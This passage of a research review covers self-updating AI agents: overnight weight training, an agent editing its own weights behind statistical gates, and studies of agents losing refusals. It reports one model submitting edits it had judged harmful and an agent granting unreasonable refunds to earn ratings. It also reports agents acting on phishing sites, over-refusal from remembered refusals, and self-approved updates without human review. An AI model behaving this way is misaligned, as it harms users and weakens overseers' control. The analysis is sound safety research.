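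The user has three preferences in each family, and each day's request reveals one of them. For email replies, the user asks the agent to leave the reply as a draft on the first day, to give a short summary of the context on the second, and to point out anything unresolved on the third. The benchmark scores all three preferences every day, including those the day's request leaves out.

The score for a run is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1: how much of the task the agent completed, how few steps it took compared with a reference solution, and how well it followed the preferences. Suppose the agent completes 80% of a task, takes six steps where the reference takes three, and follows two of the three preferences. The run scores 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.67, or about 27 out of 100.

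The table gives scores after three nights of training. The competing methods were ReasoningBank and MemEvolve, which keep the weights frozen and store lessons outside the model, and *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trains the weights.

| Model | Overall, best competing method | Overall, Sleep-Time Training | New families, best competing method | New families, Sleep-Time Training |
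|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 21.8 | 40.8 | 12.8 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.6 | 41.0 | 21.0 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14.0 | 21.0 | 12.2 | 15.4 |

(The 30B model scores lowest despite its size. It belongs to an older generation and uses only about 3 billion of its weights at a time.)

Half of the overall score comes from tasks the agent trained on, so the scores on new task families better indicate how well it handles unfamiliar work. On those families, the 4B model still scored about twice as high as it did with any competing method, but the lead was smaller with the other two models.

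Training took an average of 12.3 GPU-hours a night for the 4B model, 13.7 for the 9B and 20.9 for the 30B. On eight H800 GPUs, that is about 1.5 to 2.6 hours, short enough to finish overnight. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, training would cost about $25 to $42 a night for one user, plus the cost of GPT-5.6-Luna.

### What the agent learned

These gains are large but hard to interpret, because Liu and colleagues report only the combined score. If the agent in the example above did the same work in three steps instead of six, its score would double to 53. Several tool calls made at once count as one step, so an agent could raise its score substantially just by grouping its calls. That would be useful, but it wouldn't mean the agent finished more tasks or understood the user better.

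The evidence that the weights hold the user's preferences is also weaker than it looks. When the requests no longer contained any preferences, the trained 4B agent's score fell only from 40.8 to 39.3, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the agent had learned them. But the score with MemEvolve stayed at 20.6, and the score with ReasoningBank rose from 20.9 to 23.5. Removing the preferences from the requests made little difference with any method, perhaps because the original request revealed only one preference out of three. Separate preference scores from before and after training would show whether the agent had learned them.

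The comparison also omits the untrained models. The closest substitute is ReasoningBank, which adds notes without changing the weights. Also missing is an agent trained on GPT-5.6-Luna's corrections of someone else's tasks, so there is no way to tell how much the agent gained from this user's work and how much from having a stronger teacher. The 4B and 9B models scored almost the same with this method, although the 9B did much better with every other method, so the teaching may matter more than the student's starting point.

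Both halves of the night's training seem necessary. The 4B agent scored 24.3 with supervised training alone, 23.7 with reinforcement learning alone, and 40.8 with both. Liu and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the demonstrations make the agent good enough to succeed sometimes, and reinforcement learning can then build on those successes. But the three nights contain only six supervised updates and at most twelve reinforcement updates, so each single-stage version also had less training than the combined version. Six updates may be too few to show what demonstrations can do alone.

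After the third night, the 4B agent scored 45.4 on the first day's tasks, 48.4 on the second's and 50.6 on the third's. This is good retention, but the test is easy because the same 20 families return every day with the same preferences, so the third night's training also repeats lessons from the first. Mouchon's image classifier, which received new categories in new batches, forgot older material when training replayed only recent material. Sleep-Time Training also protects older lessons by shortening the supervised training each night. Under that schedule, supervised training stops on the fourth night, but a real assistant would have to keep learning for months.

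### Checked examples and untested weights

A demonstration must pass three kinds of check before the agent trains on it. GPT-5.6-Luna reviews it against the request, automatic tests inspect the state of the simulated services, and further rules reject invalid tool calls, unresolved errors and runs that are too long. While GPT-5.6-Luna revises a demonstration, the procedure also tests it against fixed rules written for that training task. The competing methods did not have these tests. For a real user's errands, somebody would have to write the rules first.

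The checks require an environment that can be reset, such as a simulated mailbox. Emails sent from a real mailbox cannot be taken back. In an earlier design called Sleep-Time Evolving, Liu, He and colleagues proposed building imagined environments from the day's records and training the agent in them. If an imagined mailbox copies the real one inaccurately, the agent's actions could pass every test there and still fail in the real mailbox.

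Every task in STT-Bench has a solution, and the procedure discards attempts that GPT-5.6-Luna cannot repair. So the agent sees some examples of restraint, such as leaving an email as a draft, but none in which the right result is to tell the user that the task is impossible. Even if each example is correct, the collection can teach the agent to keep trying when it should stop. Someone would have to give the new model an impossible task to find this fault, because inspecting the examples one at a time would not reveal it.

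Liu and colleagues could easily have added a gate for the new weights, because they already evaluated the model before and after each part of the night's training. Leaving it out makes sense in an experiment, since picking the checkpoint with the best test score would have exaggerated the method's success, but that reason doesn't apply to a deployed assistant. MemEvolve, one of the methods that Sleep-Time Training beat, does have a gate. It tests each new version of its memory program against the old one on only four tasks and keeps the better one.

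Liu and colleagues report no safety tests of the trained models. Some of the benchmark's rules check that the agent didn't send a message it should have left as a draft or alter unrelated records. These rules measure how well it does its assigned work, but not whether it still refuses harmful requests after three nights of training or has become more likely to obey instructions an outsider has hidden in an email.

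### The teacher also marks the exam

GPT-5.6-Luna writes the demonstrations, repairs the faulty steps, assigns the rewards and then judges much of the final benchmark. As a safeguard, the calls that assign rewards aren't told which runs GPT-5.6-Luna repaired, and neither they nor the repair calls are given the hidden preferences or the marking criteria. Even so, the agent spends three nights learning to act and write like the model that will judge much of its work.

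In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that this can inflate scores. They trained small "student" models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then had the large models compare the students' answers. GPT-4o and Gemini each favoured its own student. On average, a student's win rate when its own teacher judged it was 24% or 28% higher than its average under the two judges, depending on which small model they trained. There was almost no such effect between GPT-4o and Llama. The bias was strongest for the smallest students and on subjective questions.

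STT-Bench should be less vulnerable than a general comparison of answers, because the judge marks specific points and has a log of what the agent did. A program counts the steps and scores 349 of the 1,021 checks. But GPT-5.6-Luna scores 401 of the 431 checks on the user's preferences, the most subjective part. Liu and colleagues used a Gemini model as the judge when they calibrated the benchmark with reference solutions. Using it to mark the trained agents too would show how much of the lead depends on the judge.

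### OpenClaw-RL and MetaClaw

OpenClaw-RL trains the agent during use rather than overnight. It learns from whatever follows each of the agent's actions, such as a user's reply or the result of a tool call. A judge model uses what followed to score the action +1, 0 or −1. When a reply contains a usable correction, the judge also turns it into a hint, and the agent learns to answer as it would have if given the hint. In personal use, the system updates the weights after every 16 examples and passes them to the running agent.

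The judge's instructions define success as the user saying thanks or moving on, or a tool returning a result without an error. The shop agent from earlier would therefore earn +1 when a late refund goes through and probably another +1 when the customer thanks it. If it refused and the customer asked again, it would get −1. The instructions don't tell the judge to check the shop's refund policy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that misleading or malicious feedback could poison the model and call for stronger filtering of the training data.

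In tests with simulated users, the measure was how many sessions the system needed before it met a user's preferences three times in a row. When three users shared one model, the system took 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.5 and 14.9 for two systems that store notes. When each user had a separate model, it took 15.0 sessions, and both note systems took 15.1. For a single user, training the weights therefore took about as many sessions as storing notes, although it saves space in the context.

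The preferences were also shallow. One simulated teacher wanted friendly comments on homework, which the test detected by looking for phrases such as "well done!". After training, the model wrote a long paragraph of praise where it had previously just stated the right answer. It also claimed, without evidence, that many students miss the step of converting weeks to days, but the test didn't measure accuracy.

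In their comparison, Liu and colleagues ran a reduced version of OpenClaw-RL that learned only from tool results, not from user replies or hints. When Wang and colleagues left out the hints in their shared-model test, the number of sessions rose from 10.3 to 14.1. The full system might therefore have scored higher than 21.8, at least on a benchmark with a user who replies.

*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines quick written instructions with slower weight training. When the agent fails, a language model writes a new instruction, such as to back up a file before changing it, and the agent can use it immediately. The system trains the weights only while the user is away, which it infers from set sleeping hours, half an hour without keyboard or mouse activity, or a meeting in the user's calendar. It then swaps in the new weights without an acceptance test.

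MetaClaw labels each episode with the version of the instructions in use and discards episodes from outdated versions before training. Otherwise, if the agent failed because it lacked an instruction and the system then added it, training on the old failure would penalise the model for a problem that no longer exists.

On 346 questions from 30 simulated workdays, the instructions alone raised the accuracy of the model Kimi-K2.5 from 21.4% to 28.3%, and training the weights as well raised it to 40.6%. The share of file-editing tasks it completed without error stayed at 2.0% with the instructions alone and rose to 16.5% with training. But its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell slightly, because training had shifted the model towards working with files. A gate based only on overall accuracy would have missed this loss.

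### Separate lessons and tested updates

Overnight training could do less damage if each lesson stayed separate. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) stores each lesson in its own adapter and leaves the base model frozen. When the agent fails a task, it writes up to 24 short training examples from its own mistakes, without a stronger teacher model, and trains an adapter of about 85 megabytes on them. The unmodified model always attempts a task first. The system loads the adapter from the most similar past task, or trains a new one, only if that attempt fails.

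This raised success on GAIA, a test of research tasks, from 38.8% to 55.8%. A new lesson cannot overwrite an old one, and an operator can remove a bad lesson by deleting its file. But the method needs a reliable signal that the agent has failed, which graders provided in these tests. Loading the wrong adapter also made the agent perform worse than loading none. Many repairs didn't last. When the agent retried 185 previously failed tasks three times each, it solved 18.9% of them all three times, compared with 9.7% for the base model with the same number of attempts.

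The other precaution is to test the updated agent itself. *Safe Personal RSI* (Kicker Research Team, 2026) does this for a health assistant, though it updates only the assistant's written instructions. It runs the current and proposed versions on the same cases, such as an email from a stranger asking for medical details. The proposed version replaces the current one only if it is no riskier and still does its job.

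The team tried two deliberately risky edits on three models, and the procedure rejected 20 of 21 attempts to adopt them, twelve on risk and eight on usefulness. On one model, Qwen3-14B, adopting the edits without the test would have raised violations in 140 attacks from 21 to 39 or 55. The test may still miss rarer faults, because a version can pass after as few as five runs. An update that causes a violation in 20% of runs would show none in five runs about a third of the time.

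## A household agent that edits and tests its own weights

Sleep-Time Training starts using new weights each morning without testing them. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tests every change to its weights before keeping it, with no person approving the result. Over four nights it kept one change, which raised the share of household tasks it completed from 41.6% to 45.2%.

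At night, this agent writes short programs that overwrite some of its own weights, instead of training on examples. It then runs itself with and without the change and compares the results.

### The night that kept an edit

The agent is Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, working in the text-based household simulation ALFWorld. It has 50 steps to complete a task, such as cooling a mug and putting it in a cabinet, and gives one command per step. If it is still reasoning after 512 tokens, the limit for each reply, the program cuts it off and the step achieves nothing.

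One wasted step makes another more likely. The program sends the last 30 characters of the cut-off reply to the simulator as if they were a command, and this fragment then appears in the agent's history for the next two steps. The agent wastes the next step 27% of the time if the previous one wasn't wasted, and 80% of the time after six or more wasted steps in a row.

Each night, the agent receives a record of 128 practice tasks and a request to fix the failure shown in the record. On the second night, 1,366 of the 4,418 recorded steps (31%) had ended without an action. The agent searched the record with code and found that the replies in all of those steps had reached the token limit.

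It then looked for a cause in its *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. It compared the hidden states behind concise replies with those behind replies that ran too long. The difference between them was a direction, a pattern in these numbers that an edit can strengthen or weaken.

The agent first removed this pattern from the output of the last layer, then tried an edit in layer 48, and saw no clear effect either time. In layer 16, its first edit seemed to make replies longer, so it reversed the edit and made it stronger. This time wasted steps clearly fell. The edit it eventually kept was

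$$W \leftarrow W + 10\,uu^{\top}W$$

where $W$ is one table of weights (a tensor) in layer 16 and $u$ is the direction, scaled to length 1. Whatever this table contributes along $u$ becomes eleven times as large, and the rest of its output stays the same. The network's other 1,183 tensors don't change.

The agent's edit looks more like the result of trial and error than of a diagnosis. The agent began by removing the pattern, but the edit that worked strengthened it, in a layer far from the one where the agent had measured it. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) raises the same concern about weight editing in general, that a model may find a successful edit by search without understanding the network. A reviewer could read the agent's few lines of code and easily undo the change, but the code doesn't show why the change works, so the case for keeping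 it rests on the tests.

### Paired tests and reserved tasks

In a *paired test*, the edited agent and the current one attempt the same tasks with the same random seeds, the numbers that control the random choices in their replies. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two versions on task $i$, the average difference over $m$ tasks and its standard error are

$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}(d_i-\bar{d})^2}{m(m-1)}}$$

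Neither version can look better just by getting easier tasks. The agent's instructions are to treat any difference within two standard errors as noise and to judge its edits mainly by wasted steps. Every task has many steps, so a change in wasted steps shows up sooner than a change in completed tasks.

The agent ran 13 paired tests that night. Five clearly favoured the edit it was testing, and none clearly counted against it. After the first clear success, the agent tried the same edit on tasks it hadn't used before and couldn't distinguish the effect from noise, so it compared four strengths of the edit. The strongest reduced wasted steps but made the agent repeat itself more, and it chose a milder one.

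An agent that runs many tests can still mistake a useless edit for an improvement. In a single test, a useless edit has about a 2.3% chance of looking better by more than two standard errors. If an agent tests 20 useless edits once each and keeps any that look better by that margin, it has about a 37% chance of keeping at least one.

Such an agent can also choose tests that can't reveal harm. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of mathematics problems by largely the same group, describes a model with 9 billion weights that tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, where its accuracy couldn't fall. The model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy on new problems from 47.5% to zero.

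*Reserved tasks* are tasks that the agent cannot use while it develops an edit. Fan and colleagues set aside 300 of their 3,553 practice tasks, and the program blocks any attempt to run them. When the agent has an edit it wants to keep, it can ask for a *confirmation*, a single paired test on 256 reserved tasks. After that it can only submit the edit or withdraw it. An edit that scored well by luck during development has no advantage on the reserved tasks. In the example with 20 useless edits, adding a confirmation cuts the chance of keeping one from 37% to under 1%.

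In the second night's confirmation, the share of wasted steps fell by 6.3 percentage points (standard error 1.1) and the share of completed tasks rose by 3.9 points (standard error 2.1). Only the first difference was larger than two standard errors. This result met the rule, which requires a clear fall in the failure, here wasted steps, and no clear fall in completed tasks. The night's run took 7.7 hours on one GPU, including 2.3 hours for the confirmation.

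### Results on new tasks

The researchers then ran both versions on held-out tasks that the agent had never used at night, 48 times each.

| Measure | Unchanged agent | Edited agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 41.6% | 45.2% |
| Tasks completed in rooms absent from practice | 37.8% | 42.2% |
| Steps without an action | 45.9% | 39.5% |
| Steps per attempt | 38.5 | 37.2 |
| Tokens per attempt | 15,100 | 13,900 |

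The improvement in completed tasks is small but well supported, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 5.2 points. The researchers chose the main measure and the threshold for success before running the test. They had already tried a version with eight runs per task, but its results were too noisy.

This improvement would be hard to see by reading transcripts. Among pairs of attempts at the same task with the same seed, 15.5% changed from failure to success with the edit and 11.9% changed from success to failure. A person who compared ten pairs could easily conclude that the edit had made the agent worse.

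The failure that the agent repaired came partly from the experiment's own settings. The researchers had turned off the model's thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before replying, and the 512-token limit and the fragments in the history were also their choices. An engineer might have raised the limit or removed the fragments instead. The main test compares the edited agent only with the unchanged one, so it can't show whether a simpler fix would have worked as well. The edit does save tokens, which a higher limit probably wouldn't.

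### The other nights and the smaller models

The 27B agent withdrew its edits on the other three nights. Fan and colleagues also tried the procedure with three smaller models from the same family.

| Agent | Its own paired tests | Confirmation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27B, first night | No edit helped | Not run | Withdrawn |
| 27B, second night | 5 of 13 clearly for the edit, none against | 6.3 points fewer wasted steps | Kept |
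| 27B, third night | None clearly for, 2 of 14 clearly against | Not run | Withdrawn |
| 27B, fourth night | None clearly for | No gain | Withdrawn |
| 9B | None run | 0.5 points fewer wasted steps, within the noise | Withdrawn |
| 4B | 14 of 15 clearly against | Not run | Withdrawn |
| 2B | None run | Not run | Completed too few tasks (7.8%) to begin |

On the fourth night, the 27B agent appeared to complete more tasks in its tests with an edit, though the gain never exceeded two standard errors. It did no better on the reserved tasks, so it concluded that it had fitted the edit to the practice tasks and withdrew it.

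The 9B agent wrote and ran 154 programs but never submitted a test request. It once stored a request in a variable, where the system couldn't read it, and waited for results. When it ran out of turns, the system ran the confirmation automatically and the agent withdrew its edit. The 9B model in the mathematics study had no such confirmation and ended with zero accuracy. These were single runs on different tasks, but they suggest that a gate should run whether or not the agent requests it.

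After the improvement itself, the paper's strongest result is that every failed edit left the agent's weights unchanged. But the two edits that failed a confirmation were ineffective rather than clearly harmful. The agents had already caught the harmful ones with their own tests, so the confirmation was never needed to stop a damaging edit.

The agent's weights changed only once during the four nights that Fan and colleagues call "multi-round, stable, continual self-improvement". The agent was therefore identical after the second, third and fourth nights, so its steady performance is unsurprising. One success in four nights gives an exact 95% interval of about 1% to 81% for the long-run success rate. A single edit also can't show how several would combine, and Wen lists interactions between updates among the central constraints on self-improvement.

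The mathematics study has more kept edits but doesn't fill this gap. In eight sessions with a check on reserved problems, the 27B model withdrew from five and submitted an edit in three. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points. Each session started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. Accuracy rose each time a new edit replaced the last, but three edits in random order would show the same pattern one time in six.

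### "No human intervention"

The paper says that the agent upgrades itself with "no human intervention". This is true during a night, when no person chooses or approves the edit. But people had already supplied thousands of practice tasks with automatic scoring and written the goal, the advice on method and the rule for keeping an edit. The opening message gave the number of replies that had reached the token limit, but not a cause. The researchers also provided a tool for weakening a direction in a tensor, which the agent used with a negative strength to make its edit.

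The researchers also improved the gate between nights. On the first night, the agent's comparisons typically covered 16 tasks, too few to distinguish a modest improvement from luck. They then required at least 64 tasks in short tests and had the system mark differences within the noise. The agent found its successful edit the next night. One night under each set of rules can't prove that the change was responsible, but an agent left alone with the original rules might have kept withdrawing everything.

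The agent decides whether to submit an edit. It is instructed to submit only an edit that meets the rule, but the researchers don't describe anything that would enforce this. In the mathematics study, the 9B model concluded that its changes "made things worse or had no effect" and submitted them anyway. A short program could apply the rule more reliably. It would also stay the same from night to night, whereas once the agent keeps an edit, the edited model judges the next one.

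The rule could also allow drift. Each night the agent compares the new version with the previous night's, and a fall in completed tasks counts only if it exceeds two standard errors, or about four points on the reserved tasks. An edit that really lowered completion by two points would pass this part of the check about 85% of the time. Ten such edits would lower completion by 20 points, and the agent would not detect the decline because it never compares new versions with a fixed one, such as the original weights.

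The reserved tasks would also become less useful with repeated use. Each confirmation takes 256 tasks from the same 300, so any two confirmations share at least 212. Over hundreds of nights, the gate would increasingly favour edits that happen to suit those tasks. An operator could prevent this by regularly replacing the tasks, but that would add to the human work.

The group's position on human review is less settled than the claim suggests. In the mathematics paper, dated two days earlier, Fan and colleagues ask that every model produced by self-editing be evaluated for safety as well as performance, and that a person confirm it before use.

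### Side effects outside the household

All the measures in the household study concern household tasks. Fan and colleagues report no tests of whether the edited agent still refuses harmful requests, answers honestly or does unrelated work as well as before.

These tests matter because the edit affects everything the model does, and it seems to work partly by making the model reconsider less often. The unchanged agent reached the token limit in 3% of its replies without the words "Wait", "However" or "Actually", and in 95% of those with three or more. After the edit, the share of replies with none of these words rose from 42% to 48%. Hesitation mostly wastes steps when the task is to put a vase in a safe, but it is more useful when a shop agent is about to grant a refund on day forty-one.

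Other researchers working on weight editing do look for side effects. Takehi and colleagues introduced the approach in a November 2026 blog post, in which they had a language model edit a much smaller one. The smaller model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and it also got better at following instructions. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) includes side effects in its scoring, so a repair that lowers the edited model's performance on unrelated tests by 10% loses 20% of its score.

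The models tested in *WeightBench* largely failed to make targeted repairs without damaging other abilities. Four of the tasks involved networks that get stuck in loops while reasoning, a fault related to the household agent's. Only two of the four models that attempted these tasks scored above zero on any of them. *WeightBench* strictly limits how often a model can run the network it is editing, so its results may understate what an agent could do with a night of testing.

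Fan and colleagues' confirmation step already runs both versions on tasks the agent can't see, so it could also include reserved tests of refusals, honesty and general ability. Someone would have to decide which abilities to test and how much loss to accept. The agent's record of household chores contains no evidence about either.

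## Loss of safe behaviour in agents that learn from ordinary tasks

Other studies of self-updating agents do test whether the agents stop refusing requests they used to refuse. Many of the agents became less safe, even though they had learned only from ordinary tasks, without interference from an attacker.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, examined the problem most broadly. Their paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses the word *misevolution* for self-improvement that goes wrong in ways nobody intended. It covers four routes:

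- **Model:** the agent trains its own weights.
- **Memory:** the weights stay frozen, but the agent reuses records or lessons from earlier tasks.
- **Tools:** the agent writes a program for one task and keeps it for later ones, or adopts a program from the internet.
- **Workflow:** the system rearranges the steps by which a model produces an answer, such as drafting, checking and choosing.

Most of the tests compare how an agent responds to harmful requests before and after it learns. The *refusal rate* is the share of these requests it declines, and the *attack success rate* is the share it carries out. The "attacks" are mostly plain requests from the testers, and the agent never learns from them.

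### Self-training on coding problems

In a method called Absolute Zero, a model sets itself coding problems, solves them and earns rewards when running the code confirms its answers. Shao and colleagues tested four Qwen2.5 models before and after this training. HarmBench and SALAD-Bench are general collections of harmful requests, and the last column covers 160 requests for malicious code.

| Model | Safe responses, HarmBench | Safe responses, SALAD-Bench | Malicious code requests refused |
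|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | Not tested |
| General, 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | Not tested |
| Coding, 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coding, 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

HarmBench has only 400 requests, so the smallest fall there amounts to 18 responses and could be noise. SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000, so falls of six to nine points are unlikely to be due to chance. All four models also got worse on a third collection, HEx-PHI.

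A model can look less safe just because it has become more competent. HEx-PHI, for example, counts a response as safe unless it fully carries out the harmful request, so a clumsy attempt counts as safe. The last column avoids this problem because useless code doesn't count as a refusal. The smaller coding model went from about 50 clear refusals to one.

However, these models refused only about a third of those requests before self-training. The general models were base versions, without the training that normally teaches a model to refuse, so their results are weak evidence of what self-training does to a model with strong safety training. Better evidence comes from Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model already trained as an assistant, which also became less safe after the AgentGen method trained it on automatically generated planning tasks.

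Shao and colleagues suspect that safety training is easily lost because developers add it late and its effects are shallow. When they repeated the Absolute Zero training on the 7B models and tested the models every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

### The computer-use agent

SEAgent operates a computer by looking at screenshots and choosing clicks and keystrokes. It started as UI-TARS-7B-DPO, a model with 7 billion weights, and trained on tasks that a second model made harder as the agent improved.

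The researchers tested the agent before and after on 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a benchmark of risky computer tasks. In some cases the user asks for something harmful, and in others the agent comes across a danger while working, such as a phishing site (a fake web page that steals passwords).

After training, the agent's completion rate for unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. On phishing sites, it rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. The agent also began to act on some requests it had previously refused. For example, when a user wanted to put a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten people on social media, the trained agent opened an image editor and began adding a caption.

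The overall rise is more than two standard errors, but each of the ten scenarios had only about 14 cases. The phishing percentages before and after don't fit the same number of cases, since 18.2% could be two of eleven and 71.4% could be five of seven. In the CAPTCHA scenario, unsafe completions fell from 44.4% to 12.5%.

Greater skill could explain part of the increase, because a better agent finishes more tasks of every kind. However, Shao and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether the agent had set out to do something unsafe, and that measure got worse in most scenarios. The phishing result matters more for ordinary users than the lost refusals, because an agent can end up on a fake page without a malicious user.

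### Good lessons and a burning candle

An agent can lose safe behaviour even when its weights are frozen. Qwen3-Coder-480B, a far larger model, worked on 50 ordinary software problems over three rounds with SE-Agent, a method that distils strategies from past attempts. The researchers then gave it the same 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 159 without the stored strategies and 87 with them in its context. With the strategies, 33 of its answers counted as successful attacks.

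Apart from the difference in strategies, the second prompt told the model to use its memories to help complete the current task, and that instruction alone may discourage refusals.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, looked more closely at the cause by testing seven models with frozen weights that learned only from harmless tasks. In one set of experiments, Agent Workflow Memory extracted reusable procedures from 812 web tasks or 269 household tasks, and the set of procedures then stayed fixed. The agent received the three most relevant procedures for each new task. The table shows attack success rates for five of the models before and after learning.

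| Model | Harmful browser tasks | Risky web tasks | Hazardous household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% → 50.0% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% → 23.0% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% → 61.0% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% → 53.0% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% → 77.0% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

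Some of these changes are small, such as Claude's rise of six tasks out of 100 on the browser tasks. But the other two models also got worse on all three tests, so the change is in the same direction in all 21 comparisons.

The second memory method, ReasoningBank, adds lessons as the agent works. In one household test, the agent was asked to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. It retrieved lessons about switching on key items such as lights, finding and moving objects, and dividing a task into steps. It used all three to plan how to put the burning candle in the cabinet.

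Zhao and colleagues conclude that this kind of experience makes agents more likely to carry tasks out. The lessons describe how to proceed, and harmless tasks give an agent little reason to record when to stop. The candle lessons are accurate, unlike the notes that models made worse by rewriting them, and a human reviewer would probably approve every one.

Three annotators examined the cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most involved either an action that is dangerous only in some settings, such as lighting something, or general advice about getting a task done. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the memories had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output. Those agents had previously been counted as safe because formatting errors made them fail. Part of the increase in unsafe responses on household tasks therefore came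 from agents becoming better able to carry out the tasks rather than less cautious.

To rule out the effect of a longer prompt, the researchers replaced the lessons with an equal amount of extra instructions. GPT-4o's attack success rate on the browser tasks was 51% with the lessons, 38% with the extra instructions and 37% with neither. This control removed both the lessons and the wording that introduces them, so it can't fully separate their effects. But the number of lessons also mattered. In a household test with Qwen3-14B, agents that retrieved seven or nine lessons behaved less safely than those that retrieved one or three.

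Most of the decline in safety came early, and none of the seven models returned to its starting level. In a run of more than 800 steps with Qwen3-32B, the attack success rate rose from about 52% to just over 55%. This small rise over such a long run only weakly supports the researchers' suggestion that safety keeps getting worse.

By late 2026 all of these models were about a year old or older, and newer ones may handle memories more carefully. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still got worse, even though it started out safer and had the lowest rates on both web tests.

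### One refund and a high rating

A simulation by Shao and colleagues closely resembles the case of the shop agent that learned to grant late refunds. A customer service agent based on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds, and the customers' ratings went into its memory. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested it on ten requests.

The agent's behaviour changed little for 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and by round 60 its behaviour had abruptly become much less safe. It had begun to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. This was one run with a small test, but it suggests that regular testing may give no warning of some failures. A single episode can cause such a failure when the agent retrieves it repeatedly.

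The researchers also wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each came with invented memories of six past episodes, three successful and three not, that made a bad shortcut appear to work. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave no unsafe responses without these memories. With them, an average of 71.8% of responses were unsafe. In one medical case, a user had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

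GPT-5 did best and Gemini 2.5 Pro worst, so general ability did not guarantee safe behaviour. But the researchers had designed the memories to mislead, and the customer service prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. The result therefore shows how readily models follow a misleading record, but not how often ordinary use would produce one.

### Reused tools and three attempts at an answer

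For the tool route, eight models each faced 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. The second was similar but needed more care. On average, the agents handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely, because the tool was flawed or because they used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data, as its task required. It later used the same tool on medical records and left in ages and postcodes, which might be enough to identify the patients. The 65.5% figure is harder to interpret, because it doesn't measure how often the same agents would have made such mistakes if they had written new code each time.

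A program called AFlow spent 20 rounds searching for a better workflow for solving ordinary programming problems. The best one had the model write three answers and then combine them or choose among them. With this workflow, the refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

Nothing in this workflow looks dangerous, but the selection step tended to prefer the most detailed answer, and a refusal has little detail. If a model refuses 36.3% of the time, three independent attempts will all be refusals only $0.363^3$, or about 4.8%, of the time. A step that always chose code over a refusal would come close to the observed result. (Attempts at the same request aren't really independent, so something else probably contributed.)

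### How much the safeguards recovered

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each route. They gave the 7B general model a short round of safety training after its self-training. They told agents with memories to treat those memories as references, not rules, and to decide independently. They added a safety reminder to the workflow's selection step.

| Measure | Before learning | After learning | With the remedy | Share of the loss recovered |
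|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training: safe responses, HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
| Memory: malicious code requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Memory: safe responses in the 40 invented cases | 100% | 28.2% | 48.6% | 28% |
| Workflow: malicious code requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

The evidence is weakest for the best result in the table, because the model had lost 18 safe responses out of 400 and regained 13, and both numbers are small enough for chance to matter. Testing the coding models would have been more informative, since they had lost nearly all their refusals. The researchers also added the safety training after the self-training, so the experiment can't show whether mixing safety examples into the self-training would have prevented the loss.

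The instruction about memories costs almost nothing, but most of the lost refusals did not come back.

To test how agents adopt tools from the internet, the researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular projects, so this test does involve an attacker. The best of six models rejected only 7.3% of the copies. When prompted to assess safety first, it rejected 69.0%.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn caution from its own refusals. They added 50 harmful tasks to the agent's ordinary work and controlled what it remembered about them. An agent that remembered only carrying out the harmful tasks became less safe than one with only harmless experience. The attack success rate rose much less when the agent remembered refusing them, but it then refused too often and completed fewer ordinary tasks. Household agents with both kinds of memory fell between these two in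 safety and usefulness.

The over-refusal may be partly due to the number of harmful tasks. Fifty is a lot compared with the 106 harmless web tasks in the researchers' main experiments with ReasoningBank, and most deployed agents would meet fewer harmful tasks. The researchers also knew which tasks were harmful and sorted the memories accordingly, but an agent that fails to recognise a harmful task will record it as a success.

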